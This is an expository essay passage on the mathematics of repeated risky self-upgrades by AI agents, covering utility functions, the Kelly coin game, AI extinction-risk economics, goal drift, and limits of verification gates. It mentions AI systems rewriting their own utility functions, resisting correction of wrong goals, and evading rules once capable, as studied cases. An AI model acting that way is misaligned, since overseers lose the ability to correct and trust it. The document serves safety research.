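In the logarithmic column, safer upgrades make the agent *less* likely to survive. The first tenfold reduction in the risk per upgrade leads the agent to make about twenty times as many upgrades, and later tenfold reductions lead it to make about ten times as many, so its total risk rises towards 63%. Reducing the risk per upgrade from 1% to 0.1% would therefore not protect this agent from ruin. With the higher coefficients, the number of upgrades grows only slowly as the risk per upgrade falls, so the total risk falls too.

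A finite penalty for ruin doesn't stop an agent with linear utility from accepting a long series of upgrades. Suppose the agent counts ruin as a loss of 1,000 times its current holdings. It would refuse a single upgrade with a 1% chance of ruin, because the expected penalty is 10 times its current holdings and the expected gain is about 0.09 times. But it would accept a series of 100 such upgrades, because its expected holdings rise to about 5,040 times their current level and the expected penalty is 634 times.

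### A ceiling on what the agent wants

Another fix is to cap the benefits. Suppose an agent's utility is linear up to a million times its starting amount and flat beyond that. It accepts 145 upgrades, which take it just over the cap, and then has no reason to risk another. Its chance of reaching the cap is 23%.

This agent does stop, but until it is almost at the ceiling it is as reckless as the ordinary linear agent. Its chance of survival depends on the height of the ceiling:

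| Ceiling (start = 1) | Upgrades accepted | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 73 | 48% |
| 1 million | 145 | 23% |
| 1 billion | 218 | 11% |

Every thousandfold increase roughly halves the chance of survival. An agent whose ceiling is the number of problems it could solve with a galaxy's resources has a bounded utility function, but in practice it behaves much like an agent without a ceiling. The ceiling also helps only if the agent's successors keep it.

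### The coin-flipping game

An agent with a ceiling is much safer if it can also choose how much to stake. The best-known example is an experiment in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016), which gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Haghani and Dewey told the players that the coin came up heads 60% of the time. Players could stake any part of their money on each flip and would receive their final balance, up to a maximum of $250 that they learned about only when a bet could take them to it.

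With these odds the Kelly stake is 20%. Haghani and Dewey estimated by simulation that a player who staked any fixed share between 10% and 20% would reach the maximum about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and another 28% went bust, defined as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91. Eighteen players staked everything on one flip. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and some tried to recover their losses by doubling up.

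Not all of that was foolish, however. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, shows that a player with logarithmic utility and money outside the game can rationally stake up to 100% of their balance. Someone with $100 in the bank and $25 in the game has $125 altogether, so for a single flip they should stake a fifth of that, which is the whole $25. Outside wealth has the same effect here as the finite value of ruin did above. Losing the $25 does not ruin the player, just as ruin was not infinitely bad for the agent that stood 5 above it. Outside wealth can't explain the bets on tails, though.

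In *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, the essayist Gwern works out exactly how a player should bet to get the highest expected payout, using the same backward reasoning that we applied to the linear agent. Perfect play over 300 flips, roughly as many as fit into half an hour, earns $246.61 on average. In simulations, betting a fixed 20% of the bankroll earns about $236, and the best fixed share is 12%.

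An agent that maximises expected value over the whole game bets like Kelly only in a loose sense. With one, two or three flips left, the best stake from a $25 bankroll is all of it. With about 70 left, it is $5, which happens to equal the Kelly stake, and with 150 left it is $3 or $4. The stake is smaller when more flips remain because a player with plenty of time has no need to hurry towards a fixed maximum.

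The player's caution comes from the $250 maximum together with the freedom to stake less than everything. Without the maximum, even a player who plans all 300 flips perfectly stakes everything every time if the goal is the highest expected payout. That strategy has an expected payout of about $10²⁵, but the chance of winning anything is about 3 in 10⁶⁷. An AI that must put its whole self through each upgrade lacks the freedom to stake less, which is why the agent with a millionfold ceiling reaches it only 23% of the time, while a perfect player of the coin game almost always reaches the maximum.

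### Reckless or timid

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every choice of utility function has a drawback, so choosing a better one does not fully solve the problem. In its example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, so you will almost certainly die that night.

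The running example has the same structure, with a smaller prize and a larger risk at each step. Beckstead and Thomas use the paradox to sort all theories of how good a gamble is into three groups.

A theory is *reckless* if, for any guaranteed payoff and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the guarantee. It is *timid* if, however strictly we define "slight", there are cases in which no increase in a payoff's size outweighs a slight drop in its probability. And it is *non-transitive* if A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

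Every theory has at least one of these properties. If a theory is not timid, we can start with a guaranteed payoff and repeatedly lower the probability slightly while raising the payoff enough to make each new gamble better than the last. After finitely many steps, the probability is as small as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the guarantee, so the theory is reckless. Samuelson used circular preferences as an objection to a rule, and Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept them either, so they concentrate on timidity and recklessness.

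An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if its utility for finite payoffs has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. Linear and square-root agents are reckless. The agent with a millionfold ceiling is timid, as are the agents above with coefficients of 2 and 3, whose utility can never exceed 6 and 5.5 respectively. Whether the logarithmic agent is reckless or timid depends on the utility it assigns to ruin. If that utility is minus infinity, the agent is extremely timid and won't trade a certain payoff for any gamble that risks ruin, however large the prize. If it is finite, the agent is reckless, because a logarithm has no upper limit.

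The logarithmic agent stopped after 47 upgrades only because the prizes were too small. It would stop in the devil's game too, for the same reason. If it values one year of life at 5 units of utility more than death, it takes 997 of the trades and then refuses, with a 37% chance of 10⁹⁹⁷ years. But suppose each successful upgrade multiplies its *utility* by 1.1. From a starting utility of 5, the first upgrade must multiply its holdings by about 1.65, the tenth by 3.3 and the fiftieth by about 10²³. Its utility then grows as the linear agent's holdings did, so it accepts every upgrade too.

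No upgrade we know of brings gains on that scale, and physical limits may rule them out. But a logarithmic agent only has to expect such gains to keep accepting risky upgrades. Its safety depends on its forecast of how fast its abilities will grow, and an AI that expects an intelligence explosion could be very optimistic.

Timidity also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9% chance is never better than this, however many lives it would save. In a second raffle, a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred has a fault and saves only 999. This seems clearly better. In a third, a win saves 100,000 lives but a fault saves 998, and so on. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a fault saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the last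 raffle is better than the first, which contradicts the timid theory.

Timid agents also have to care about things they cannot influence. If value has a ceiling, the good an act does depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, which may depend on what happened long ago in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find it absurd that great achievements in remote galaxies could make it unimportant to help hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. A ceiling also doesn't stop an agent from betting on unlikely outcomes. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, the inhabitants of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but can't rule out that somebody forged them. If the past was good, the world is already near its ceiling and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A timid agent might therefore prefer helping a few people in the unlikely case that the records are false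 to helping everyone alive if they are true.

Beckstead and Thomas build a version of the St Petersburg game whose prizes grow so fast that any reckless agent ranks the gamble above every prize it could pay. Whatever the agent wins, it would rather give the prize back and play again. Under a few weak assumptions, a reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain.

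An agent might try to avoid both problems by ignoring very small probabilities, an idea that Beckstead and Thomas trace to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The result depends on what the agent counts as one gamble. If it judges each upgrade separately and ignores risks below 2%, it ignores the 1% risk every time and ends up ruined. If it judges whole plans and ignores outcomes with a probability below 1%, it disregards the enormous winnings of very long series of upgrades. But with linear utility it still makes around 450 upgrades, which leaves it barely a 1% chance of survival. Beckstead and Thomas add that the agent would treat two nearly identical probabilities very differently if one were just above the threshold and the other just below.

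If an agent is unsure which utility function is right, a reckless one may also end up determining its choices. Suppose an AI is 99.9% confident in a function that runs from 0 to 1 and gives linear utility the remaining 0.1%. If it averages the two, the linear part contributes $0.001 \times 1.089^n$ after $n$ upgrades, which exceeds the other function's maximum of 1 from the 82nd upgrade on. In a long enough series, this agent accepts every upgrade. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this happens to anyone who handles such uncertainty by maximising expected utility and gives any credence to a reckless theory.

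One response is to give up on having a theory for such cases. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge. It adds that people managed without the theory for most of history and can sometimes violate it without being irrational. That seems a reasonable attitude for a person who is offered strange tickets by the devil, but it is less helpful to someone designing an agent that will face a long series of upgrades. With or without a theory, the agent has to accept or refuse each upgrade, and unless it accepts them all, it will have to refuse one that looks just as good as the last one it accepted.

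### How much extinction risk would log utility accept?

The economist Charles Jones applied the same kind of calculation to a whole society. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should go on using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. (A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024.) In his first model, using the AI for $T$ years multiplies consumption per person by $e^{gT}$, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. Death has a utility of zero. Jones shows that people should stop when

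$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. On the right, $g$ is the growth the AI brings and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility the left side is $\bar u + \ln c$, where the constant $\bar u$ sets how much better life is than death. This is the continuous form of the stopping rule from the running example, with $g/\delta$ in place of $99 \ln 1.1$.

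Jones estimates the left side for the United States today at about 6. American estimates value the life of someone with 40 years to live at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times what an average person consumes. He assumes AI raises growth to 10% a year and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up".

At a risk of 1%, the right side is 10, and the results depend mostly on how sharply utility curves:

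| Risk-aversion coefficient | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side is 5, already below 6, so people with any of these utility functions should switch the AI off at once. The logarithmic society therefore goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none when the yearly risk doubles from 1% to 2%. Oddly, as with the logarithmic agent above, a lower yearly risk can lead to a higher total risk. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, a logarithmic society would use the AI for 940 years and accept a 61% chance of extinction.

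The starting assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption matters as much as the growth rate. If it were worth four, a logarithmic society would accept a 45% risk of extinction at the 1% yearly rate, and if it were worth nine, about 10%. Jones points out that poor people, whose consumption is low, would be more willing to take the gamble than rich ones.

In a second model, people face a risk only once, when they adopt the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without the AI, growth stays at an ordinary 2% a year. He also considers a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and a case in which AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

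| Coefficient | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk of extinction, because utility has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. With a coefficient of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for a singularity. This is the preference for infinite payoffs that Beckstead and Thomas describe, reproduced in an economic model. Jones calls the result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes coefficients above 1.

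Longer lives change the answer because extra years do not run into the ceiling. Doubling a lifetime and risking its loss are measured in the same units, so a society that would accept a 4.9% risk for faster growth will accept 29% if the death rate also halves. Jones then lowers the discount rate so that the distant future counts for more. If death rates do not change, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls to 3.1% at a coefficient of 2, because there is more to lose. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the extra years of all future generations now count almost fully.

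These figures leave out several things that could make a society more cautious. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that the model misses the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. In the terms used here, the objection is that Jones sets the utility of ruin too close to that of the present. Jones also leaves out spending on safety. If that spending can lower the risk, he writes, it may be best to delay using the AI, and his calculations would apply only once the risk can't be lowered further.

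## Do the dangers of successive upgrades really compound?

Jones's society runs the same risk every year it uses the AI, and the agent in the running example runs the same 1% risk at every upgrade. Neither gets safer with practice or learns about the danger. It matters whether this is realistic, because the chance of surviving a long series depends more on how the risk changes than on its size at the start.

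### A billion modifications

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that even a tiny fixed risk per modification is too much for a self-modifying AI. If each modification has its own independent chance of warping the system's goals, he told critics in an online discussion, those chances add up to near certainty over a billion modifications. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, gave this as his reason for studying self-modification with mathematical logic. He wrote that the total probability of catastrophe should not have "a significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification", meaning a new risk at each step.

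He was criticizing developers who would settle for a design they gave a 40% chance of working. He thought their 60% estimate of disaster was too low, because a design that carries a new risk with every modification will almost certainly fail eventually.

The odds are a little better than he suggests. If each step carries a small risk $r$, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is close to $e^{-rn}$. Over a billion steps, a risk of one in a hundred million leaves a survival probability of 0.005%, but one in a billion leaves 37%, and one in ten billion leaves 90%. So a small enough fixed risk does not become a near certainty over a billion steps. A billion risks of one in a billion sum to 1, but the probability that at least one of them occurs is 63%. Yudkowsky has also said that he would be content with a risk of $10^{-100}$ per modification, which would add up to almost nothing.

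A billion is also a very large number of upgrades, equal to one every three seconds for a century. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *What I Think, If Not Why* measures time in sequential computer operations, with about 10¹⁵ in a week for processors that perform two billion a second. A billion modifications in a week would leave about a million operations for each. Companies that release a few models a year are far below these rates.

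The number of modifications also depends on what counts as one. If an engineer splits an upgrade with a 1% risk into a thousand small edits, the total risk is still about 1%, so each edit carries about a thousandth of it. A huge number of steps is alarming only if every change, however small, carries some minimum risk.

### Can later versions repair an early mistake?

Critics replied that a bug doesn't have to last for a billion modifications. The fourth or tenth version of the system may find a flaw that its designers missed, in which case the chance of failure need not compound. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that this depends on where the flaw is. If it affects how the system judges changes to itself, the system may mistake the flaw for correct behaviour, or approve changes that introduce more flaws.

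Both sides have a point, since they have different flaws in mind. Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw, and each later upgrade has a 50% chance of removing it. The system is then flawed about 2% of the time, and that share doesn't grow. Now suppose that one flaw in a thousand disables the system's ability to find it. Such a flaw is permanent, so it counts as ruin. The risk of ruin is then 0.001% per upgrade, and the chance of avoiding it is 99% over 1,000 upgrades and 37% over 100,000. Without repair, that chance would fall to 37% after 100 upgrades. Repair therefore allows a thousand times as many upgrades for the same risk, but the danger still accumulates. These figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that a flawed version does no irreversible damage before a later one repairs it.

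### Risks that shrink

The risk per upgrade might also fall. If the first upgrade carries a 1% risk, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the risks add up to about 1.11% however many upgrades follow. Defenders of the billion-modifications argument asked what would make the risk fall this way. They argued that people or weaker AIs would have to solve a great many problems for the system, and doubted there would be enough help or time.

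That is a question about AI systems, and the mathematics leaves it open. If $r_k$ is the risk at the $k$th upgrade, the chance of surviving $n$ upgrades is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-r_k) \approx e^{-(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n)},$$

where the approximation holds for small risks. Mathematicians call the series of risks summable if its total stays finite however many terms it has. As long as no single risk is 100%, an endless series leaves some chance of survival if its risks are summable, and none if they are not.

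| Risk at the $n$th upgrade | After 100 | After 1 million | After 1 billion | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/$n$ | 95% | 87% | 81% | 0 |
| 0.01/$n^2$ | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| one in a billion | almost 100% | 99.9% | 37% | 0 |

The second and third schedules both start at 1% and fall. With 0.01/$n^2$, the risks total about 1.6%, nearly all of it from the first few dozen upgrades. With 0.01/$n$, the total grows without limit, so ruin is eventually certain, but the total is only 0.21 after a billion upgrades. The chance of survival drops to one half after about 7 × 10²⁹ upgrades. At one upgrade a second, that would take more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

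The limit can also make a fairly safe schedule look dangerous. A constant risk of one in a billion per upgrade is not summable, yet its total risk stays below that of the 0.01/$n^2$ schedule for the first 16 million upgrades. An agent that expects to make a thousand upgrades should add up the risks of those thousand and ignore whether the infinite series converges.

A summable risk can still be large. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes an AI that at first improves itself haphazardly, making changes that help on balance but may alter its values. Once it is capable enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, they stay fixed in whatever state they have reached. Yudkowsky expects this by default from researchers with a shallow understanding of their system. If the haphazard phase lasted for 200 upgrades at a 1% risk each, the original values would have a 13% chance of surviving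 it, and that probability would not fall afterwards.

**Cost** may stop the risk from falling at all. Suppose an agent can cut the risk of any upgrade by a factor of ten, but the extra checking takes one percentage point off the gain. It can choose a 10% gain with a 1% risk, a 9% gain with a 0.1% risk, or an 8% gain with a 0.01% risk. A linear agent compares

$$0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.0890, \qquad 0.999 \times 1.09 = 1.0889, \qquad 0.9999 \times 1.08 = 1.0799,$$

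and picks the riskiest option every time, by a tiny margin. Over 500 upgrades, this earns it about 4% more expected value than the middle option, and lowers its chance of survival from 61% to 0.7%. An agent with square-root utility picks the middle option, but it too picks the same one every time, so its risk stays at 0.1% for ever. A constant risk per upgrade is therefore more than a convenient assumption, because some agents would choose it.

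One of Yudkowsky's critics suggested a condition from martingale theory. The critic would score the system's state from 0 to 1, where 0 is ruin, and allow only upgrades that don't lower the score on average. Because the score can't exceed 1, the probability that it is above 0 at any later time is at least its average at that time, which is at least the present score. A system that scores 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of never being ruined, even if every upgrade carries some risk.

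The condition is very demanding. To balance a 1% chance of the score falling to 0, a successful upgrade has to multiply it by 1/0.99. A score that starts at 0.9 can rise this way only ten times before the next increase would take it past 1. The condition therefore rules out any endless series of upgrades that each carry the same risk, but it doesn't show how to make the risks smaller. The most natural score would be the probability that the system is never ruined, which is what we wanted to know in the first place.

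### One flaw behind all the failures

The risks may also have a common cause. In the case based on Conitzer's candles, either all upgrades of a certain kind were fatal or none were. A milder version is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system's design contains a flaw that brings a 1% risk of ruin at every upgrade, and a 90% chance that it contains no flaw and the upgrades are safe. The chance of surviving $n$ upgrades is

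$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.99^n,$$

which never falls below 90%. The first upgrade carries a risk of 0.1%. An engineer who took this for an independent risk of 0.1% at each upgrade would expect a 61% chance of surviving 500 upgrades and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The two models agree completely about the first upgrade, so nobody could tell them apart by studying it alone.

A record of safe upgrades does help. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the flaw after 100 of them is

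$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99^{100}}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{100}} \approx 3.9\%,$$

and after 1,000 it is about one in 200,000. The risk per upgrade falls with it, from 0.1% to 0.04% after the first hundred, although nobody has improved the system. These risks are summable. The calculation suits an engineer who would still be there to see a failure, though perhaps not an agent that stakes its whole self.

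Even the engineer needs a record of upgrades that really were safe. If the flaw alters the system's goals, and people would notice only one such failure in ten, 100 apparently safe upgrades lower the probability of the flaw from 10% to just 9.1%. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. A flaw that brings a one-in-a-million risk per upgrade would almost certainly not cause a failure in 100 upgrades, so the probability of the flaw stays at practically 10%, even though such a flaw would be fatal over a billion upgrades.

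More often, engineers will suspect a constant risk without knowing how large it is. Suppose their estimate averages 1%, with most of the probability on risks extremely close to zero but none on zero itself. For one such distribution (the beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 0.99), updating on each safe upgrade gives a risk of exactly 0.01/$n$ at the $n$th. This is the second schedule in the table, which has an 81% chance of surviving a billion upgrades but leads to certain ruin in the end. Ruin is certain because these engineers gave no credence to a perfectly safe design, whereas the engineer who suspected a flaw gave it 90%. No finite number of safe upgrades can show which of them is right, because a risk of zero can't be distinguished from a sufficiently small one.

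Shared causes also explain the appeal of mathematical proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes a deterministic logical system in which all agents share the same axioms, so that one agent can trust its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true. If the axioms are true, the proofs hold at every step. If they are false, the failures all have the same source. The series of gambles becomes a single gamble on the axioms. (Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, carries this work over to agents that maximize expected utility, asking which of their properties persist through self-modification.)

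All of these calculations assume that the hundredth upgrade is the same kind of thing as the first. Self-upgrades are meant to change what the system can do, so this assumption is the weakest point of any argument from experience. Suppose the flaw is that the system obeys a rule only because it hasn't yet found a way round it. While the system is too weak to find one, it will obey the rule whether or not it has the flaw. The probability of the flaw therefore stays at 10%, however many safe upgrades we see during that time.

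Each substantially new kind of system may therefore bring a new 10% chance of a flaw. Within one kind, the chance of survival levels off at 90%, as before. But the chance of surviving ten kinds is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and the chance of surviving fifty is 0.5%. On this model, the danger compounds with the number of new kinds of system, and the number of upgrades within each kind hardly matters.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that accumulate

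Ruin in the model is a single event, but goals may also change a little at a time. Small errors do little harm if something keeps correcting them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that accidental changes to a program needed only the usual engineering remedies, such as redundancy. Suppose a system stores its goals in one place, and each upgrade has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting them. Over a billion upgrades, corruption is practically certain. Suppose instead that the system keeps three copies, each with the same independent risk, and after each upgrade restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. The correction fails only if two copies are corrupted in the same upgrade, which has a probability of about 3 in 10¹² per upgrade, or about 0.3% over a billion upgrades.

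Keeping three copies of an AI's goals protects against accidental changes, because the majority of copies shows what the goals should be. It doesn't protect against an upgrade that deliberately rewrites the goals, since the upgrade will change all three copies and the majority vote will then preserve the new goals.

Tests can catch a loss of ability, but an upgraded version with slightly different goals may pass them all. It may know what its designers intended without that knowledge affecting what it pursues. This gives less reason to hope that a clumsy early system will repair itself as it gets smarter. Greater intelligence should make it better at pursuing some goal, but there is no obvious reason it would adopt the one its designers had in mind.

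Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes to build in the missing correction. His system has a "metagoal", an instruction about how its other goals may change. In the simplest version, each change in the goals must be smaller than the one before by at least a constant factor $c < 1$:

$$d(G_{t+1}, G_t) < c \cdot d(G_t, G_{t-1}),$$

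where $G_t$ stands for the goals at step $t$ and $d$ measures how different two sets of goals are. The changes then form a summable series. If the first has size 1, all of them together come to less than $1/(1-c)$, which is 2 if each change is at most half the size of the last and 10 if it is at most nine tenths. Goals that move this way settle down. How far they have moved by then depends mostly on the earliest changes, which the system makes when it is least capable of judging them.

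Goertzel doesn't expect the changes to shrink to zero, because a real system keeps meeting new situations that shift its goals. He compares the metagoal to a restoring force and these shifts to a disturbance, and expects the two to balance, so that the goals keep fluctuating slightly. He offers this as a sketch, without full proofs.

Small fluctuations can still add up. If the goals are modelled as a point on a line that receives a random nudge of typical size 1 at each upgrade, the point will typically be 1,000 units from its starting place after a million upgrades. If each upgrade also moves it a tenth of the way back towards the start, it will typically be only about 2.3 units away, however many upgrades follow. This correction has to be towards the original goals. Goertzel's rule compares each set of goals with the one before, so it limits the speed of the drift but doesn't pull the goals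 back towards the originals.

He argues that the system as a whole will nevertheless settle into a stable pattern, relying on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. The theorem says that if each step of a process brings any two points closer together by a constant factor, the process approaches the same fixed point wherever it starts. If the theorem applied to the system's goals along with everything else about it, the goals it ended up with would not depend on the ones its designers gave it. This kind of stability is little use to designers who wanted to preserve the goals they chose, unless they could arrange for the fixed point to lie close to those goals.

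Designers could try to store the original goals in a part of the system that no upgrade may change, and compare every later version against them. Goertzel doubts that this would work, because the adaptable parts of a system will often get around the fixed ones. He also doubts that an exact copy of anyone's goals would be worth keeping, since human goals are ambiguous and change over time. His alternative metagoals let the goals keep changing at a moderate pace. A system that follows them would accumulate some drift by design, and its designers would have to decide in advance how much to accept.

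## Can checking each upgrade make the danger fall fast enough?

The risk per upgrade does not fall on its own. The obvious way to reduce it is to check each upgrade and stop the bad ones before the system commits to them. The agent could judge each change in advance, or its developers could require every change to pass a test or a proof.

### An agent that never misjudges

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the ideal case. At each step, the agent acts in the world and also chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the goals it will have from the next step on. Whether this self-modification does harm depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

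One kind of agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. Everitt and colleagues imagine such an agent playing chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. The agent does best by setting its utility to the maximum for every position, after which it has no reason to play well. A second kind does not foresee that changing itself will change its later actions, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident.

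The third kind foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is the best available, every later policy it adopts will do equally well by the original goals. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that would act badly after any observation has a strictly lower expected value than one that acts well in all cases. The agent therefore chooses the latter, and each successor reasons in the same way.

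Being able to modify itself doesn't lower this agent's expected utility, as judged by its own goals and beliefs. But if its designers gave it the wrong goals, it will resist attempts to correct them. It may also accept a change that will probably destroy it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues give as an example of a self-modifying agent, rewrites its code only when it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. If its utility is linear, 0.99 × 1.1 > 1 is such a proof, so it would accept every upgrade in the running example.

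### Small errors of choice

Real agents don't always find the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) let the same kind of agent make choices that fall short of the best expected value by at most a small $\varepsilon$. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so its expected discounted earnings from any point on are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

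The trouble comes from the discounting. If the agent's policy at step $t$ will lose an amount $d$ from then on, that loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}d$ when the agent chooses at the start. It can therefore overlook any loss for which $\gamma^{t-1}d \le \varepsilon$. The worst expected loss at step $t$, compared with keeping the original policy, is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

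If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent can earn at most 100, so its margin of error at the start is one part in 100,000.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 101 | 0.003 |
| 501 | 0.15 |
| 1,001 | 23 |
| 1,147 | 100 |

For example, suppose one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the agent adopts a policy that takes the good action for 1,146 steps and the bad one from then on. Measured at the start, the switch lowers the policy's value by slightly less than 0.001, which is within the margin of error. By step 1,147, the agent's value is 0 by its original standard.

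Greater accuracy delays total loss very little, since an agent with a margin ten times smaller can reach it about 229 steps later. Heavier discounting brings it forward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the original margin, the worst case reaches total loss at step 89. If the designers care as little about the distant future as the agent does, this doesn't matter to them. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers often use discounting only to make planning tractable, and in that case the loss does matter.

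Errors in the agent's goals or beliefs do not grow in this way. If the agent always chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 at each step, it may lose up to 0.2 out of 100, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its beliefs about what will happen next are wrong by 0.001 instead, the bound is 18, also constant. The agent acts consistently on its slightly wrong goals or beliefs, so by the argument for the ideal case it has no reason to adopt a successor that does worse by them. It has no reason to correct the error either. These bounds assume that the agent's goals and beliefs are about equally accurate everywhere, but they might be much further off if upgrades take an AI into unfamiliar situations.

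Tětek and colleagues describe the worst that can happen when all we know about an agent is that its errors stay within the margin. They say that not every such agent will do this badly. Their agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody can correct it. Random errors, as likely to fall on the next step as on the thousandth, might do far less harm. But the result shows that knowing an agent's choices are nearly perfect today is not enough to guarantee that its distant successors will be any good.

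### Passing good upgrades and blocking bad ones

Someone outside the agent could test each proposed change before it takes effect. The test can let a bad change through or block a good one, and making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep both under control indefinitely. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th proposal if it is unsafe, and $a_n$ the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

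$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk across all upgrades finite. The second requires the system to keep accepting safe changes without limit, since a gate that rejected everything would meet the first condition but allow no upgrades.

A statistical test looks at some features of a proposal and decides whether it resembles past safe ones. If unsafe proposals sometimes look the same, the test can't accept any safe ones without accepting some unsafe ones too. Scrivens expresses this with a standard inequality,

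$$a_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, and $C$ depends on how different safe and unsafe proposals look. Pushing $\delta_n$ towards zero therefore drags $a_n$ down with it.

Suppose the test gives each proposal a score, and that safe proposals score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. The best possible test then behaves as follows:

| Unsafe proposals accepted | Safe proposals accepted |
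|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 in a million | 87 in a million |

For this test, one version of the inequality is $a_n \le 2.72\,\delta_n^{2/3}$. If the developers use the summable schedule $\delta_n = 0.01/n^2$, the $a_n$ sum to less than 0.46. So even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one in total on average, however long the series went on.

Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict whenever the risk falls like $1/n^p$ with $p$ above 1. A statistical test can in principle meet both if the risk falls more slowly, on a schedule such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, whose sum is only just finite. He therefore adds a second theorem that covers every schedule over a limited series. If the total risk over $N$ proposals, the sum of the $\delta_n$, is capped at $B$, the gate can expect to accept the most safe proposals by spreading the risk evenly.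 That maximum is $N$ times the acceptance rate at $\delta = B/N$. With $B = 1$, it is about 9 for a hundred proposals, 33 for ten thousand and 87 for a million.

### How strict is a budget of 1?

Scrivens writes that a finite total risk makes the system "almost surely safe", but it leaves only some chance of safety. With a budget of 1 spread evenly over a million unsafe proposals, that chance is 37%, which is too low for a careful gate. Cutting the budget to 0.01 would lower the ceiling on safe acceptances from 87 to about two.

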